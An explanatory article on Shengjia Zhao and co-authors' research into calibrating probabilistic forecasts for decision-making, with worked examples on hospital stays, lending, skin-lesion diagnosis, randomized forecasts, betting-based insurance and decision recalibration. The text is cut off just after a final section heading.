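# Shengjia Zhao's research on calibration and forecasts for decision-making

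## What a user needs to know before acting on a forecast

A probabilistic forecast gives each possible outcome a probability, such as a 60% chance of rain or a 20% chance that a skin lesion is malignant. Between 2020 and 2022, Shengjia Zhao, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University, and several co-authors studied when a person can safely act on such a forecast without seeing how the model behind it works. Zhao finished his doctorate in 2022 under Stefano Ermon, who co-wrote the papers, and then joined OpenAI. In July 2025, Meta named him chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI division.

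Zhao (2022), in *Uncertainty and information for machine learning powered decision-making*, his Stanford thesis, describes a change in how people obtain machine-learning models. Specialists used to train a model for one task and deploy it themselves. Now a provider often trains one general model and offers it as a service. Large technology companies run image and text classifiers that outside developers build into their apps, and websites publish weather, traffic and COVID forecasts for millions of people. These users have no view of the training or of the ways the model fails, and nobody has fitted it to their particular task. True probabilities would remove the worry, but in most cases a model cannot output those exactly. Zhao therefore set a more modest target: probabilities that users cannot tell apart from the true ones in the decisions they face. He applied the idea to medical diagnosis,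 flight delays and poverty prediction. (The thesis has another part, on how much usable information a dataset holds for someone with limited computing power, which is largely a separate project.)

In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) imagine a company that supplies many healthcare providers with one model, which estimates the probability of various skin diseases from an image of a lesion. The company may have trained the model to minimize a standard measure of error, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. But how harmful a missed cancer or a needless biopsy is depends on which treatments a provider has available, so it differs between providers and can change when a provider adds or drops a treatment. A provider therefore can't conclude from a low squared error that its own decisions will turn out well.

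### From a probability to an action

A loss function gives a number for how bad each action is under each outcome. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of calibration theory, gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and going without it on a wet day has a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) for carrying the umbrella and 0.9 × p for leaving it at home. The two are equal at p = 0.1, so a walker with these losses should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is 10% or more. The action with the lowest expected loss, if one takes the forecast probabilities as true, is called the Bayes decision.

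A courier who finds the umbrella a real nuisance might assign a loss of 0.5 to each of the two mistakes, which puts the courier's cutoff at 50%. On a day with a 30% forecast, the walker carries an umbrella and the courier doesn't, and both are acting correctly on the forecast. But the same forecast error can affect them differently. If the true chance of rain that day is only 5%, the walker has made the wrong choice because of the error, while the courier would have made the same choice without it. A provider with thousands of users can't know which of its errors will matter to which users.

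### Right on average, wrong for both groups

For a yes-or-no outcome, a forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it rains on 60% of the days for which the forecast is 60%. Gopalan and Hu note that a different calibrated forecaster might put the chance of rain on one of those same days at 30%. Both can be calibrated because they group the days differently. Someone who reads "60%" for tomorrow therefore learns how often it rains on the days the forecaster groups with tomorrow, but tomorrow may not be typical of those days.

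Many outcomes are numbers, such as the length of a hospital stay, which is the running example in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). The model predicts such an outcome with a cumulative distribution function, or CDF, which gives for every number of days the probability that the stay is no longer than that. If the CDF equals 0.5 at five days, five days is the predicted median. Average calibration means that the actual stay falls below the predicted median for half of all patients, below the predicted 10% point for a tenth of them, and so on at every level. Formally, if F is the CDF predicted for a patient and Y is the patient's actual stay, average calibration requires Pr(F(Y) ≤ c) = c for every c between 0 and 1, where the probability is taken over the whole population.

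The weakness is in the last clause. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, observe that a forecaster can meet this condition even if the outcome is always on one side of the predicted median for men and always on the other side for women. In an invented example, a model gives 50 men and 50 women the same forecast of a stay between 0 and 10 days, with every length equally likely and a median of 5. The men's stays are actually spread evenly between 5 and 10 days, and the women's between 0 and 5.

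| Stay shorter than | Forecast probability | All 100 patients | The 50 men | The 50 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 days | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 7.5 days | 75% | 75% | 50% | 100% |

Over all 100 patients, the forecast is calibrated at every quantile level. The outcome falls below the predicted median exactly 50% of the time, yet that median is too low for every man and too high for every woman. Zhao and colleagues point out that in lending, a bank that overestimates credit risk for one gender denies loans unfairly, while a bank that underestimates it makes a mistake that group can exploit.

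An obvious fix is group calibration, which requires average calibration within each of a set of named groups. The hospital model would fail this test, since none of the men leave before their predicted median. But someone has to name the groups in advance, or at least be able to work out who belongs to them from the model's inputs. A hospital can't test its forecasts on patients who live alone if, for privacy reasons, it never recorded who does. Small groups are also easy to overlook. Gopalan and Hu give the example of patients with a particular medical history who make up a small fraction of the data. If there are 2 such patients in every 100, the model can predict too short a stay for both, and the number of patients who leave before their predicted median only falls from 50 to 49.

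Distribution calibration requires that, among all inputs given the same predicted distribution, outcomes follow that distribution. If the skin model gives 500 patients a forecast of 70% benign mole, 20% melanoma and 10% something else, then about 350 of them should have a benign mole, 100 a melanoma and 50 something else. This condition is stronger than average calibration, but it is hard to check because a detailed model seldom outputs exactly the same distribution twice.

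Distribution calibration still would not have helped the men and women in the hospital, because all 100 received the same forecast and their pooled stays match it perfectly. The error would show only if the model gave the two sexes different forecasts. Suppose men keep the forecast of 0 to 10 days while women get one of 2 to 12 days, with every length in each range equally likely. Suppose also that the real stays are spread evenly from 5 to 10 days for men and from 2 to 7 for women. Average calibration still holds, since the men's stays fill the upper half of their forecast range and the women's fill the lower half of theirs. But distribution calibration fails, because nobody with the 0-to-10 forecast leaves before day 5.

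### The constant forecast

The hospital's first model, which gave everybody the same forecast, is an example of a general method: using the whole population's distribution of outcomes as the forecast for every case. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) use this method to distinguish calibration from accuracy. Because every case gets the same forecast, checking calibration means comparing that forecast with the outcome frequencies across all cases. Those are the population's frequencies, which are exactly what the model forecast, so it is guaranteed to be calibrated even though it uses no features of the individual case.

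In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a weather service could publish "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated. The walker would carry an umbrella every day and the courier never would, so neither would have any reason to read the forecast again. In the skin-lesion paper, Zhao and colleagues say such predictors have "no practical use". That seems right, so a user learns very little from a provider who advertises only calibration.

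The constant forecast lacks sharpness, or how concentrated a forecast is. For numerical outcomes, Sahoo and colleagues relate sharpness to the width of the prediction intervals. The forecast of 0 to 10 days puts 80% of its probability between day 1 and day 9, an interval eight days wide. In the first group of patients, men stay 5 to 10 days and women 0 to 5. A model that forecast exactly those ranges for each sex would have 80% intervals four days wide, and it would be calibrated for each sex as well as overall. Sharpness isn't useful by itself either, because a model that predicts a stay of six days, give or take an hour, for everyone is extremely sharp but nearly always wrong.

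### Three questions

Suppose the hospital must decide, for each of these first 100 patients, whether to promise the bed to somebody new from day 5. The loss is 3 for promising a bed that turns out to be occupied and 1 for failing to promise a bed that turns out to be free. The constant forecast gives each patient a one-half chance of leaving by day 5, so promising the bed has an expected loss of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and not promising it has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The Bayes decision is therefore to promise no beds. The manager would like to know three things before following it.

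**Is the forecast right for this case?** The forecast isn't right here, because every woman leaves by day 5 and no man does. A manager who knew this would promise only the women's beds and lose nothing. A real manager can't easily find this out, since no two patients are identical and each has only one outcome. Average accuracy doesn't show whether a forecast is right for a particular patient. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2020) describes a medical service whose predictions are accurate for 70% of patients. They could be accurate for Alice and not for Bob, or the other way round, and Alice can't tell which. Measured squared error doesn't show how far the probabilities are from the truth either. As Gopalan and Hu explain, it is the sum of the forecaster's distance from the true probabilities and the randomness of the outcomes, and an observer sees only the total.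 A large error could come from a bad model or from a good model of something close to a coin toss.

**Is acting on the forecast the best policy?** In this example, it is for a manager who has only the forecast to go on. The 100 cases look identical to that manager, who can promise every bed, promise none, or promise some at random, and promising none is best. Simeone gives the general result that if a forecast is distribution calibrated, the Bayes decision does best on average among all policies that use no other information about the case. This result does not cover a manager who also knows each patient's sex and can use it to do better.

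**What loss should I expect?** The forecast implies an average loss of 0.5 per patient. The hospital actually leaves 50 women's beds unpromised at a loss of 1 each, so the average loss over 100 patients is also 0.5. The loss gap, the difference between the predicted and actual average loss, is therefore zero. Users need the predicted loss in advance because outcomes often arrive late or never. For example, a hospital may be unable to follow up all of its patients.

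Average calibration alone would not have guaranteed that the expected loss matched the actual loss. In the variant where women receive the 2-to-12-day forecast, the predicted chance of leaving by day 5 is 50% for men and 30% for women, so the manager again promises no beds and expects to lose 0.4 per patient. The true chances are 0% for men and 60% for women, and the actual loss is 0.3. Here the hospital loses less than expected, but with a different loss function or cutoff it could just as easily lose more.

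A forecast can be wrong about every individual and still support the best available policy and an exact budget, so Zhao and his co-authors needed more than one method. For individual cases, they proposed randomized forecasts, which are drawn partly by chance so that calibration can hold for each input. They also proposed bets between forecaster and user, which secure the expected gain the forecast implied for the user but don't correct the forecast. For choosing a policy and estimating its expected loss, they proposed decision calibration, which adjusts a trained model to a stated set of loss functions. Threshold calibration covers the expected loss when the outcome is a number and the user chooses between two actions using a cutoff, as the hospital does with its beds. These last two methods give guarantees only about averages over a population, so they don't assure Alice of anything about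 her own case.

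## Getting a guarantee for a single case

To assure Alice of something about her own case, a forecaster needs individual calibration, meaning calibration for each input separately. Nobody can check this by counting outcomes, because each patient has only one. In a 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues proved that more data does not help if the forecaster is deterministic, meaning it always returns the same forecast for the same input. They then showed how randomizing the forecast changes this.

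### Two hospitals with the same data

An auditor uses data on past patients to pass or fail the earlier model, which forecasts a stay of 0 to 10 days for everyone. In hospital A, each patient's stay really is random over that range. In hospital B, each patient's record determines the stay exactly, but the rule is so irregular that the stays look random. If no two patients have the same record, the auditor receives the same kind of data from both hospitals, so a test that usually passes the model in hospital A will usually pass it in hospital B too. But the model is wrong about everyone in hospital B. For example, a patient who is certain to leave after two days is certain to stay for less than the predicted median, while the model gives that a 50% chance.

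Zhao and colleagues prove this for any test and any deterministic forecaster, as long as inputs never repeat. They measure the error on one input as the average gap, over all levels c, between c and the actual probability that F(Y) ≤ c. This error is at most 0.5. The proof draws one outcome for every possible input and keeps it fixed, which turns hospital A into a version of hospital B. Averaged over all the ways of fixing the outcomes, the model passes as often as before, so for at least one of them it passes at least as often. But its error is then at least 0.25 on every input, because F(Y) now takes a single value, and the best such value, 0.5, still leaves an average gap of 0.25. By a similar argument, no test can certify a deterministic forecaster for every large group.

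Zhao and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that individual calibration is possible "if and only if" forecasts are randomized. The "only if" is too strong, because a deterministic forecaster that happened to output every patient's true distribution would be individually calibrated, although nobody could confirm its calibration from data alone.

The proof also assumes nothing about how patients resemble one another. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that assumes similar inputs have similar outcome distributions, and estimates each distribution from an input's neighbors. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (Liu, Cai and Li, 2023) proves matching upper and lower bounds on the individual calibration error of its nonparametric methods. It links the impossibility results to the curse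 of dimensionality, which means that a patient has fewer close neighbors when more features are used to describe each patient.

### Adding a random seed

Zhao and colleagues' randomized model takes the patient's features x and a random seed r between 0 and 1, and returns a CDF. They train it so that the CDF's value at the observed outcome y equals the seed, or F(x, r)(y) = r. If training succeeds, the model is individually calibrated. The seed is below 0.5 half the time, so the outcome falls below the predicted median half the time, and the same holds at every other level. This works even if the patient's outcome is fixed, as in hospital B.

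For example, suppose the true value is 50 and the model outputs normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 5. With a seed of 0.1, the forecast must put 10% of its probability below 50, so its mean is about 56.4. With a seed of 0.9, it must put 90% below 50, so its mean is about 43.6. The mean of any one forecast may be far from 50, but across random seeds it is too high as often as it is too low.

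Anyone can now check each held-out case individually by measuring the gap between F(x, r)(y) and r. With 10,000 such cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives at most a 5% chance that the true share of large gaps exceeds the measured share by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Another theorem in the paper shows that small gaps imply individual calibration. For instance, if the gap is below 0.01 in all but one in 10,000 draws, the individual error is at most 0.02 on all but 1% of inputs.

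The training objective has two parts:

L = (1 − α) × (average of |F(x, r)(y) − r|) + α × (average of −log f(x, r)(y))

Here f is the density of the forecast distribution, and training uses a new seed for each case at every step. The first part measures calibration, and the second is the usual likelihood objective, which rewards forecasts that concentrate probability near the actual outcome. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary training, and a value near 0 puts almost all the weight on calibration.

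The second part is necessary because the first has a useless solution. A model can output an enormously wide bell curve, shifted according to the seed so that its CDF is almost exactly r at every plausible outcome. Zhao and colleagues point out that this forecaster can satisfy their condition as closely as desired.

Noisy outcomes also push the model toward wider forecasts. Suppose that patients with identical features end up at 40 half the time and at 60 half the time. With a seed of 0.5, the CDF should be close to 0.5 at both values, and keeping it within 0.02 of that requires a standard deviation of about 200. The true distribution is individually calibrated and far narrower, but it doesn't satisfy the training condition. The method is therefore most attractive where the inputs nearly determine the outcome. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that, depending on the model and the data,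 training may fail to produce an individually calibrated forecaster.

### Protecting groups that nobody named

An individually calibrated forecaster is also calibrated for any sufficiently large group of inputs, even one that an adversary picks after seeing the model. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the error is at most ε on all but a share δ of inputs, it is at most ε + δ/δ′ on any group that makes up a share δ′ or more. For example, if the error is at most 0.02 on all but 1% of inputs, it is at most 0.02 + 0.01/0.20 = 0.07 on any group of 20% or more. The worst case is a 20% group that contains all of that 1%, which then makes up 5% of the group. A tighter expression in the proof lowers the bound to 0.044. In a group of only 2%, those inputs could be half the members, and the simple bound of 0.52 is useless.

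The theorem applies only to groups that can be identified from the model's inputs. So it doesn't help the hospital that never recorded which patients live alone, unless that can be inferred from other features.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of communities, predicting crime rates from features such as racial composition. They trained models with different values of α and measured the error on the worst group containing 20% of the test data. They also checked interpretable groups, such as communities above the median on one feature and below it on another. Smaller values of α almost always gave better calibration on the worst groups, but they also widened the forecasts and lowered the likelihood.

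Ordinary recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities using held-out data, improved calibration over the whole population but did little for the worst-calibrated groups. It also changed which interpretable group was worst. With ordinary training and no recalibration, that group was communities with above-median shares of Black residents and of homes with fewer than three bedrooms. After recalibration, it was communities with above-median shares of immigrants and of dense housing.

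An outside comparison by Chung and colleagues was less favorable. They tested the randomized method against three other neural-network methods on ten prediction tasks from a nuclear fusion device, with 468 input features each. Its average calibration error was between 8.4 and 16.9 percentage points, compared with 2.3 to 5.8 for the alternatives. It was the worst calibrated on all ten tasks and the least sharp on nine. Chung and colleagues suspect the cause is the assumption that outcomes follow a normal distribution, which fits plasma poorly. If so, the fault is in this implementation, and other distributions might do better. But the seed alone doesn't guarantee good calibration on new data.

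### A bank and its applicants

Zhao and colleagues also apply the method to lending. In their example, a bank gains 1 by approving a qualified applicant, loses 3 by approving an unqualified one, and gains nothing by refusing. If p is the forecast probability that an applicant's credit score is below the bank's minimum, approval has an expected gain of (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p, so the Bayes decision is to approve when p is at most 25%.

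They write that if the forecaster is average calibrated, then of the bank's approvals "at most 25% will be to unqualified customers". They refer to Appendix A.4 for details, but the appendix contains only the 25% cutoff and the simulation set-up, not a derivation of this bound. Calibration implies only a weaker bound. An applicant who is approved but unqualified has a true score in the bottom quarter of the forecast. Average calibration puts only 25% of all applicants there, so at most 25% of all applicants are both approved and unqualified, but the percentage of approved applicants who are unqualified can be much higher.

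In an invented example, the minimum score is 50 and 100 people apply:

| Applicants | Forecast range | Forecast chance of a score below 50 | Decision | True scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 to 80 | 25% | Approve | 40 to 50 |
| 75 | 0 to 100 | 50% | Refuse | 25 to 100 |

The first 25 applicants' scores are spread evenly over the bottom quarter of their forecast range, and the other 75 applicants' scores are spread evenly over the top three quarters of theirs, so average calibration holds exactly. Yet all 25 approvals go to unqualified people, and the bank loses 75.

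Individual calibration protects the bank better, though again less than the paper's wording suggests. Zhao and colleagues write that the bank "cannot be exploited" whichever subgroup applies. With a seeded forecaster that meets the training condition, an unqualified applicant is approved only if the seed is 0.25 or lower, so each has at most a 25% chance. But if only unqualified people apply, every approval is still a mistake. If 100 people with a true score of 49 apply and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 5, the bank approves about 19 of them and loses 57. A bank with only average calibration might have approved all 100 and lost 300.

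In the simulation, based on a public credit dataset, customers applied to a bank either at random or only when they expected to gain. The second kind knew their own scores and learned from earlier customers' results. When customers applied at random, the individually calibrated forecasters earned the bank less than the ordinary one, because average calibration was already sufficient and the extra randomness only made decisions worse. When customers looked for mistakes to exploit, the individually calibrated forecasters earned the bank more than the ordinary one, and fewer unqualified people applied.

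The customers' payoffs help explain this. An unqualified customer gained 1 from approval and lost 0.5 from a refusal. With a 25% chance of approval, such a customer expects 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.125 and has no reason to apply. If the loss from a refusal were less than a third of the gain from approval, the customer could again expect to gain by applying. The bank's advantage in the simulation therefore depends partly on the assumed loss from a refusal.

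### Objections to random forecasts

The guarantee requires each person to receive a single draw. In the example with a true value of 50, averaging the forecasts over all seeds gives a bell curve centered on 50 with a standard deviation of about 7. Most users would prefer that to one draw centered on 56.4 or 43.6. But the averaged forecast fails individual calibration, with an error of 0.25, because the true value is always at its median. Here the calibration comes entirely from noise that the user would be better off without. Zhao and Ermon concede in their later paper that calibration of randomized forecasts "cannot be interpreted as forecasting correct probabilities". This seems to me the most serious objection to using randomized forecasts to guide one person's decision.

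The same problem arises with yes-or-no outcomes. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) describes two equally common cases, one where the event never happens and one where it always does. In the first case, the forecaster outputs 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. In the second, it outputs 2/3 two-thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. When it outputs 1/3, the event happens a third of the time, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated on average. Fixing one of these two outputs for each case leaves a calibration error of at least 1/6. Averaging the outputs for each case gives forecasts of 4/9 and 5/9, with an error of 4/9 according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026).

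Noarov and Roth also object that a coin flip can give two identical people different forecasts, and that this makes a model harder to audit and its results harder to reproduce. They show that randomness is unnecessary for multicalibration, a form of group calibration that also holds among people who received the same forecast. Their deterministic method needs on the order of 1/ε³ samples for an error of ε, which matches the best possible rate. Earlier deterministic methods needed about 1/ε⁶. For an error of 0.1, that means a thousand samples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A bank that can list the groups it wants to protect therefore has little reason to randomize, but the impossibility result of 2020 still applies to groups that nobody listed.

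### Insuring the user with a bet

As an alternative, Zhao and Ermon propose insuring the person who relies on a forecast, while the individual probability remains uncertain. In their example, Alice gains $10 if a medical product works for her and loses $2 if it doesn't. The service forecasts a 50% chance that it works, so she expects to gain $4. Because she doubts the forecast, she proposes a bet in which she pays the service $6 if the product works and receives $6 if it fails. She now gains $4 either way. If the service believes its forecast, it should accept, since the bet is fair at 50%.

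In general, let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let μ be its forecast probability. The user picks an action, then sets the stake b to that action's loss if the event happens minus its loss if it doesn't. The forecaster pays the user b(y − μ), or the user pays the forecaster if this amount is negative. Alice's loss is −10 if the product works and 2 if it fails, so b is −12, and the formula gives the two $6 payments. She needs to know only her own losses and the forecast.

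The forecaster may also state a margin c around its probability and keep |b| × c from each bet. With a margin of 5 percentage points, Alice pays $0.60 and is guaranteed $3.40. That equals her expected gain if the chance were 45%, the worst value within the margin.

This leaves the service open to exploitation by people who know more than it does. Zhao and Ermon address this with an algorithm that widens the margin after the forecaster loses money and narrows it after a gain. They prove that the average betting loss approaches zero as decisions accumulate, even against users who deliberately bet on the forecaster's errors, as long as stakes are capped. The bound shrinks slowly, like (log T / T)^(1/4) after T decisions, so going from ten thousand decisions to a million cuts it only about threefold. The total loss can also keep growing even as the average approaches zero. In tests on 20 simulated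 decision tasks, the average loss approached zero much sooner than the bound guarantees, while simpler ways of adjusting the margin often failed to converge.

Zhao and Ermon also used 2015 flight records to simulate an airline that offers such bets as delay insurance. Ermon Group's *A Mechanism Design Alternative to Individual Calibration*, a blog post about the paper, gives the example of a traveler who pays $100 to fly to a conference worth $200 and will miss it if the flight is late. With a 30% chance of delay, the traveler expects to gain $40. The airline pays the traveler $140 if the flight is late and collects $60 if it is on time, so the traveler gains $40 either way. An insured traveler would accept a ticket price of up to $140, while a cautious traveler without insurance might refuse to pay even $100.

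For each flight, the simulation randomly assigned 1,000 potential passengers values for the trip, the alternatives and a delay, and the airline charged the highest price at which it could sell 300 tickets. Insurance raised the airline's revenue and the combined benefit to airline and passengers. Revenue rose by around 10% when only 20% of passengers were risk averse. The simulation used real flight delays but invented passengers, and the gain depends on cautious travelers understanding the insurance and paying more because of it.

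Bets also require an outcome that both sides can observe and a loss that money can compensate for. A late flight meets both conditions far better than a missed cancer diagnosis does.

The bets also don't make the probability correct. In one experiment, Zhao and Ermon set the true probabilities themselves so they could check each forecast. Even after recalibration, the expected loss that the forecast implied for an individual decision was almost always wrong. If the true chance that Alice's product works is 10%, she would lose $0.80 on average without the bet. With the bet, she gains $4 on average, though she has still taken a treatment that fails nine times out of ten. The service loses $4.80 on average, so the two together are $0.80 worse off than if she had declined the product.

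## Recalibrating one forecast for users with different costs

Insuring users with bets requires a new bet for every decision. A provider that supplies one skin-disease model to many clinics might prefer to correct the model once, so that every clinic can act on the model's forecasts. In their 2021 skin-lesion paper, Zhao and colleagues define what such a correction must achieve and give an algorithm for it.

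### One condition, two promises

A clinic has a loss function ℓ and a rule δ that turns each forecast p̂(X) into an action. It can predict its average loss before seeing any outcomes, by treating each outcome as a random draw Ŷ from the forecast. Its actual average loss depends on the real outcomes Y. Decision calibration requires the two to match:

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))]

Here E is the average over the whole population. The provider chooses a set of loss functions to cover, and the equation must hold for every pairing of a loss in the set with a Bayes decision rule for any loss in the set. If the set contains the losses of clinics A and B, A's predicted loss must be right both when A follows its own rule and when it follows B's.

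The first guarantee, accurate loss estimation, covers the case where A follows its own rule. A's predicted loss then equals its actual loss, so A can plan for the loss in advance. The second guarantee, "no regret", is that A would not do better by switching to B's rule. A's predicted loss is no higher under its own rule than under B's, because the Bayes decision minimizes predicted loss. Predicted and actual loss are equal under both rules, so A's actual loss is also no higher under its own rule.

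This argument compares A's rule only with the rules of other users in the set. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) extends it by showing that if decision calibration is all that A knows about the forecasts, acting on them directly gives the lowest worst-case loss. Both results assume that the rule uses only the forecast. A clinic that also takes the patient's age into account needs a stronger condition, such as multicalibration.

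### Older conditions as special cases

Zhao and colleagues show that several familiar calibration conditions are equivalent to decision calibration for particular sets of users. Confidence calibration, for example, concerns only the most likely class. Among images whose top class has a probability of, say, 80%, that class should be correct 80% of the time. This is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either name a class or decline to answer, and who lose 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount in between for declining.

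Classwise calibration checks each class separately. For example, melanoma must make up 20% of the lesions with a 20% forecast of melanoma. This suits users who decide about one class at a time, with yes, no or "don't know" as the possible answers. But Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, point out that a model can be classwise calibrated for cats and for dogs and still be wrong about the chance that a picture shows one or the other. A clinic that gives the same treatment for two kinds of cancer would have the same problem.

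Distribution calibration covers every loss function, with any number of actions. This includes the losses of users who have a separate action for every subset of the classes. With 1,000 classes, such a user would have 2^1000 actions, far more than the number of treatments a clinic chooses from.

### Why a few actions make checking easier

Zhao and colleagues therefore cover all loss functions with at most K actions. A clinic with three treatments sorts its patients into three groups, one per treatment. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* that the forecasts need to be unbiased only given the action they lead to. If the average forecast in each group matches the disease frequencies there, the predicted loss is right whatever losses the clinic assigns to each outcome, because a treatment's average loss is a weighted sum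 of those frequencies.

The provider doesn't need to know those costs to run the check. For a given way of sorting patients, the largest possible loss gap, relative to the size of the losses, is

Σₐ ‖E[(Ŷ − Y) × 1(action = a)]‖

The term 1(action = a) is 1 for patients who get action a and 0 for everyone else. For each action's group of patients, the formula takes the average error in each class probability, weights it by the group's size, and computes the length of the resulting error vector. It then adds the lengths for all the groups.

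The remaining step is to check every way of sorting patients that some set of losses could produce. The boundary between two actions, where their expected losses are equal, is flat because each expected loss is a weighted sum of the class probabilities. With two classes, the boundary is a cutoff such as the umbrella carrier's 10%. With three classes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and the boundary is a straight line across it.

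Flat boundaries are simple enough that a limited number of cases can test all of them at once. With N held-out cases, C classes and K actions, the measured error differs from the true error by at most about K^(3/2) × C / √N, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Keeping this bound the same therefore requires about four times as many cases when the number of classes doubles, and about eight times as many when the number of actions doubles. For distribution calibration, the number of cases needed can grow exponentially with the number of classes.

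### The algorithm, and one round of it

In each round of recalibration, the algorithm finds the split of the held-out cases that has the largest total error. For each group in that split, it subtracts the average forecast from the observed frequencies. It then adds the difference to every forecast in the group, adjusting the result if necessary to keep the probabilities valid. The algorithm stops when no split has an error above a tolerance ε.

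In an invented example, a clinic assigns a loss of 1 to a needless treatment and 5 to a missed cancer. For a patient with cancer risk p, the expected loss is 1 − p with treatment and 5p without it, so the clinic treats anyone whose risk is above 1/6, or about 17%. The forecast risk is 60% for half of its patients and 5% for the other half.

| | Treated half | Untreated half | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
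| Forecast risk | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| Observed frequency | 45% | 10% | 27.5% |
| Predicted average loss | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| Actual average loss | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.525 |

The clinic loses 0.2 more per patient than it expected. The algorithm lowers the first group's forecasts by 15 percentage points, to 45%, and raises the second group's by 5, to 10%. Each group's forecast stays on the same side of the 17% cutoff, so the clinic treats the same people as before. It still loses 0.525 per patient, but its expected loss now matches that figure.

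A second clinic loses 1 for either mistake, so its cutoff is 50%. Before the correction, it treated the first half and expected to lose 0.225 per patient, but actually lost 0.325. After the correction, it treats nobody and its expected and actual losses are both 0.275, so unlike the first clinic, it gains a better policy as well as an accurate loss estimate.

Real forecasts vary within each group, and a shift can push some of them across a cutoff. If the first clinic had a treated patient at 30%, the correction would lower that forecast to 15% and the patient would go untreated. Correcting one split can introduce errors in another, so the algorithm may need many rounds. Each round that starts with a split error above ε reduces the average squared error of the forecasts by at least ε²/K. Squared error starts at 2 at most and can't fall below zero, so the algorithm stops after at most on the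 order of K/ε² rounds. The same argument shows that recalibration doesn't make the forecasts less accurate on the held-out data.

The proof assumes that the algorithm can find the worst split. Gradient descent, the usual search method, works poorly with sharp boundaries because moving one slightly often doesn't change any patient's group. Zhao and colleagues instead use gradual boundaries, which let a patient belong partly to several groups. This works as a heuristic, but Gopalan and colleagues later showed that the exact search is probably intractable when there are many classes.

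### What the tolerance buys

If ε is zero, limiting the number of actions does not weaken the requirement. Even with two actions, the errors must sum to zero on each side of every flat boundary. They must also sum to zero in the thin slice of forecasts between two close parallel boundaries, because subtracting the region on one side of the first boundary from the region on the same side of the second leaves only the slice. The totals for thin slices at every angle determine the errors everywhere, much as X-rays from many angles let a CT scanner reconstruct a cross-section of the body. If all the totals are zero, the average error is zero at every forecast, which is distribution calibration.

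The converse also holds. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that even approximate distribution calibration implies approximate decision calibration when losses are bounded. But approximate decision calibration does not imply approximate distribution calibration, and the saving comes from this difference.

For example, suppose a model gives 10,000 patients 10,000 different forecasts between 40% and 60%, and each patient's outcome has already been drawn at random with the forecast probability. The true probabilities are now 0% or 100%, so every forecast is off by at least 40 percentage points and distribution calibration fails badly. On either side of any cutoff, however, the forecasts that are too high and too low nearly cancel. Each side's net error, averaged over all 10,000 patients, is almost certainly below 2 points, and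 the model passes for every two-action user with ε = 0.06.

The tolerance scales with the size of the user's losses. For each action, that size is the square root of the sum of the squared losses over the possible outcomes. The largest size for the first clinic's actions is 5, so with ε = 0.01 its budget could be off by 0.05 per patient. If a missed cancer cost 1,000, the budget could be off by 10 per patient, ten times the cost of a needless treatment. Users who face rare but very costly outcomes therefore need a much smaller ε and far more data.

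### Skin lesions and photographs

Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion images in seven diagnostic categories. Their neural network was about 90% accurate. They used around 15% of the images for recalibration and 10% for testing. They compared the algorithm with two baselines: temperature scaling, which adjusts the network's confidence with a single number, and Dirichlet calibration, which learns a more flexible correction for all the classes together. They applied temperature scaling first in every run, so any further improvement was in addition to its effect.

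One test used a medically motivated loss function with two actions, treating or not treating. Before recalibration, the actual loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss. Afterwards, the two almost matched. Another test used 500 random loss functions with three actions each. Decision recalibration reduced the average and worst gaps between predicted and actual loss more than Dirichlet calibration did, and it converged in about five rounds. Accuracy rose by 0.40 ± 0.08 percentage points. With five actions, the algorithm began to overfit sooner, fitting quirks of the recalibration images that did not recur in the test images.

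The actual loss from decisions fell only slightly, so the main benefit was a better estimate of that loss. Random loss functions are also an odd way to represent clinics. Nearly every clinic considers a missed melanoma worse than a needless biopsy, but a random loss function is as likely to rank the needless biopsy as worse. The worst-off of 500 random users may also be much better off than the worst-off user the theorem covers.

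The second dataset was ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhao and colleagues took existing networks, recalibrated them on 40,000 images and tested them on 10,000, using between 10 and 1,000 classes. The loss gap shrank even with 1,000 classes, but with more classes the gains were smaller, and the method needed more rounds and overfit more. Dirichlet calibration helped with 10 classes but deteriorated much faster than their method as the number grew. Accuracy rose by 0.30% on average. Recalibration on clean images also improved the loss and its estimate on artificially corrupted ones, although the theorem doesn't cover a change in the data.

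### When the outcome is a number

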